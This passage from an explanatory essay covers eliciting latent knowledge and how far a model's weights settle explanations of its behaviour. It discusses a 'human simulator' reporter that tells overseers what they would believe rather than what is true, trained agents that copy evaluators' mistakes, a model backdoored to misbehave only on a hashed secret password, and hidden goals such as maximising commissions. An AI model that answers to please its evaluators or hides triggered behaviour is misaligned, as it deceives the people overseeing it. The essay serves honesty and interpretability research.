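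The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be honest in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

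| Camera shows | In the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Empty stand | No diamond | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond, through a trick nobody can see | No diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can correctly label cases like those in the top two rows, but the reporters give the same answers there. If people also label cases like the one in the bottom row, they will get them wrong, and the human simulator will fit the training data better than the honest reporter does because it reproduces their mistakes.

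Better labels can rule out a reporter that imitates one human observer, but not one that imitates a more thorough observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. A human operator secretly exploits number 9 and labels the case correctly, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all one hundred gets it right. The second reporter still fails if the AI later exploits some fact of physics that no human knows. AI assistants could improve human understanding and extend the labels further, but a reporter that simulates the assisted humans would again match every label.

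Another approach is to choose among reporters that fit the data equally well by rewarding those whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. This would count against the human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video and the actions look the same to a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers vary as much as the reward requires without being honest.

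Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the AI considers most probable. An AI that is capable enough and has enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. But rewarding true answers may not produce honesty if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may then produce one that says what the evaluator would believe.

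Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of short programs as working or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. The model may have learned to recognise faults, or what the engineer would call a fault. The difference appears only when a program contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that performs optimally will copy the engineer's mistakes in training if those mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn.

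The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows that such training may produce a dishonest agent but gives no probability. Real training methods also tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and nobody knows whether they favour the translator or the simulator. The theorem doesn't cover methods that reward the model for what happens inside it, rather than only for its answers.

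In the online discussion *How are you dealing with ontology identification*, a sceptic objects that people often get around impossibility results of this kind. Many problems that are very hard in the worst case are easy on average, and machine learning works well even though theorems show that no method can learn everything. The reply is that ordinary training might produce the direct translator by default, but while machine learning has succeeded on many tasks where people could check the answers, there is no such record for questions they can't check. The Alignment Research Center aimed for a method that works in every case it could think of. Its announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that the bad cases may or may not come up in practice.

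### Extending human concepts automatically

An AI may not divide the world into the same things people do. The vault's predictor might track what is at each point in space and have no single variable for "the diamond". Finding the human concept in its calculations is called ontology identification. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay responding to the original report, discusses what would follow if a method could do this reliably.

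The essay sets two requirements. The method must never produce a reporter that answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although wrong "no" answers are allowed. Given training cases that humans can label, such as plans that use only one machine in the vault, the method must also produce a reporter that answers "yes" in at least one case outside that set. The first requirement guarantees that this "yes" is correct, so the developers can add the case to their training data and apply the method again. If the method can always find another such case, the process continues until the reporter answers every question correctly.

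According to the essay, this is hard to believe, because extending a concept to unfamiliar situations depends on what people care about. In the discussion below it, a co-author imagines a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To apply "healthy" and "diamond" correctly in these cases, a reporter needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, but its training data contained only answers to simple factual questions.

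The paper reports an unsuccessful search for a proof that no such method exists. It also doesn't show that the repeated process would ever reach the end, since each round might add only one case. And if each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of making no mistakes in 100 rounds would be only 37%.

The data-processing inequality implies that repetition can't add information about the right answers beyond what the original labels, the sensor data and the AI's calculations contain. The essay assumes that some simple function of the AI's calculations gives safe answers beyond the easy cases. If that assumption is true, it provides some of the missing information, much as an assumption about Sam's planner would help to determine what he wants.

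Several commenters reply that the reporter could answer "unclear" when a concept stops making sense, and the AI could choose only plans for which the answer is a definite "yes". In many situations the diamond is plainly gone and people merely can't see it, and a reporter that handled only those would already be very useful. The objection to this is that the reporter still has to recognise which cases are unclear. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and mirroring it looks equally simple. An owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would see a healthy dog and have no reason to call the case unclear.

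## What does access to a model's internals settle?

Testers who see only a model's answers can cover a finite number of situations. A developer who also has the model's weights (its parameters) can find out what it would do in any other situation by running it, because the weights determine the probability of each possible response to every input. The weights therefore identify the model's behaviour, but the explanation of that behaviour may still be underdetermined, because different accounts of the network's algorithm or goals can fit the same weights.

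### Finding the inputs that matter

Two models that pass the same tests but behave differently elsewhere must have different weights. The theorem that finite tests can't separate such models therefore doesn't apply to someone who has the weights. But they still have to find the inputs on which a model fails. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. As with routes between cities, the number of prompts alone doesn't prove that the search is hard.

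Some searches are probably hard. For example, a programmer could build a model that misbehaves only if the prompt contains a long secret password, and store only the password's cryptographic hash in the model. The hash is easy to compute from the password but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The weights determine which prompts trigger the misbehaviour, yet an inspector may never find one. This barrier is computational, so a more capable AI might overcome it. The inspector might also notice the password check and remove it without learning the password.

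We can learn much more about a model from its weights than from a good score on ordinary text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues pointed out in *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models* (2024) that two language models can have the same test loss, which measures how well they predict typical text, and still behave very differently. If every document in the test set has matching brackets, for example, the loss doesn't show what either model would write after an unmatched one. Anyone with both sets of weights can run the models and find out.

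### Different weights, same behaviour

A network's behaviour doesn't determine its weights. A neuron in the middle of a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same thing, so a layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 3.6 million equivalent orders. If a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying all its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing ones by 10 also leaves the network's output unchanged.

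These changes don't affect any response, but rescaling can affect how the network reacts to further training. Suppose a network multiplies a positive input by *a* and then by *b*. It computes the same function with *a* = *b* = 1 as with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 10. In one small step of ordinary training, the output changes in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same example changes the second network's output about 50 times as much. Reizinger and colleagues list the response to further training among the properties that a model's predictions don't determine. A developer with the weights can measure that response by training a copy.

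### How many explanations fit one small network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a network produces its behaviour, ideally as an algorithm that people can follow. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron does, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see.

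Take a program that receives two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. It calculates the sum of the bits and 2 minus the sum, then outputs the smaller number:

| Input bits | Sum | 2 minus sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two accounts of the program fit every row. In the first, a sum of 1 or more means "there is a 1", a second number of 1 or more means "there is a 0", and the program outputs 1 if both statements are true. In the second, a sum of 2 means "both are 1", a second number of 2 means "both are 0", and the program outputs 1 if neither statement is true.

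We can distinguish the two accounts by changing a value inside the program. Suppose we enter two 1s but overwrite the sum with 0, its value when both bits are 0. Both numbers are now 0, so the program outputs 0. The first account predicts this, because "there is a 1" has become false. The second predicts an output of 1, because neither of its statements is true.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations survive tests of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. In it they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then counted the ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 per circuit on average, or more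 than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested every candidate by overwriting activations. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements in total.

The median number of circuit descriptions that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow it to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

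Some of this variety comes from reducing numbers to yes-or-no descriptions. "There is a 1" fairly summarizes the sum in the table, but it discards the difference between 1 and 2, and other summaries discard other information. Some of the variety may also come from the network copying values. If a neuron only passes its value on to a neuron in the next layer, overwriting either has the same effect, so both qualify as the place where the network stores that value. Neither kind of variety leaves any doubt about what the network outputs.

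Passing a test is also weak evidence if almost anything can pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

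### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search repeatedly and compare the circuits they find. Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) for a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of tokens followed by the start of the same sequence and has to continue it. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

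The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but those found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently picked different members of an equivalence class, and it doesn't matter which member a researcher finds when the question is whether the models copy rare words in a special way.

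Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports a case where the choice of circuit matters. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. Mahale searched for the circuit that lets GPT-2 complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the statements located the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones.

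Some of this disagreement has causes other than underdetermination. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and small circuits tended to point to late layers while large ones pointed to early layers. When Mahale compared only the layers that circuits of equal size pointed to, the statements still differed 27% of the time. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more often than chance, so they can't all be faithful copies of what GPT-2 does. Many of them may be bad explanations, unlike the 85 perfect circuits for XOR. The study covers one small model and one task.

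### Are neurons the natural units?

Part of the ambiguity comes from the choice of units. Many researchers had given up on individual neurons as units, because a single neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Since it could do so in many almost equally good ways, the groupings would mean little. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. But these features don't form a unique description either, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls them underdetermined as mechanisms.

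Neurons have the advantage that the network's arithmetic singles them out. Rotating the scales for size and brightness gave new scales that explained the drawings of balls equally well, but rotating neurons generally changes what the network does. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, and each replaces negative numbers with zero. Their outputs are then 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair of totals counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply the same rule and rotate back, we get 1 and −1 instead. We can reorder or rescale such neurons without changing what the network does, but we can't mix them.

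In 2026, several teams reported that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

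A neuron's role can look different depending on whether we examine the inputs that activate it or its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Judged by their effect on the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

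*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what they do. Given a description, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the passages that didn't activate it were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. A harder test removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do.

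Two replies on the forum LessWrong question how far these results go. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and other unusual inputs, because an explanation is most useful for inputs nobody has yet examined. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A short explanation therefore has to omit most of these neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

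People can also disagree about which neurons produced an answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer in this example is Simba. This usually made the model prefer the simpler question's answer to the right one, whereas replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

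Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower.

A committee vote works in much the same way. If a motion passes by 7 votes to 4, any two of the seven supporters could have defeated it by switching sides, so no single pair decided the result. If it passes by 11 to 0, six members would have had to switch to defeat it, and any two groups of six share at least one member. The record of the vote is complete in both cases, but the question of which members were responsible has no unique answer for a better analyst to find.

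Choosing neurons as the units removes one source of ambiguity, because two research teams can be sure they are talking about the same objects. The teams could still summarise each neuron differently or include different neurons in an explanation.

### When is the ambiguity harmless?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention, rather than by whether it matches one "real" structure. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer can therefore use either to predict where a satellite will be.

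McCormick (2026), in *Position*, likewise counts a question as settled if every mechanism that remains possible implies the same answer. McCormick writes about scientists who use AI to infer mechanisms in the world from indirect measurements, and argues that these mechanisms are "generically underdetermined" without further assumptions or better experiments.

The paper's example is Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, about 9/16 of the offspring had round yellow peas. Mendel's theory of inheritance explains this, but so does a rule that gives each offspring a 3/4 chance of round peas and, independently, a 3/4 chance of yellow ones. More plants from the same cross wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Crossing a hybrid with a plant that has wrinkled green peas would, because Mendel's theory predicts round yellow peas in only a quarter of the offspring,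 while the other rule still predicts 9/16.

A researcher with a model's weights is in a better position than Mendel because they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. McCormick's proposed standards still apply by analogy. Authors who claim to have found a mechanism should state their assumptions and at least one result that would prove the claim wrong. They should test the mechanism where its rivals predict something different. If several mechanisms remain, they should report them all, along with the conclusions those mechanisms share. McCormick adds that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption, which authors should declare.

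Whether two explanations are interchangeable depends on how they will be used. Suppose a model reveals customers' addresses whenever it reads a certain phrase, and either of two groups of neurons is enough to cause this. One team attributes the behavior to the first group, and another team attributes it to the second. Either explanation is enough to warn users about the phrase. But if a developer relies on the first and switches off only those neurons, the model will still reveal the addresses, as running it on the phrase would show.

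Different goals can explain the same recorded behavior. Suppose an AI system recommends investments, and in every recorded case it chose the one that was best for the customer and also earned the company the highest commission. The system might be trying to serve the customer or to maximize commissions. Researchers who have the weights can run the system on a case where the two goals conflict and see what it recommends.

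No such experiment can rule out the reversed account, in which the system wants customers to lose money but always chooses what it wants least. As with Sam's lunches, the reversed account predicts the same response to each input as the ordinary one. But the difference matters if a developer extracts the goal and gives it to a new system that competently pursues whatever goal it receives. That system would be a good adviser if the ordinary account is right, but would make customers lose money if the reversed account is right.
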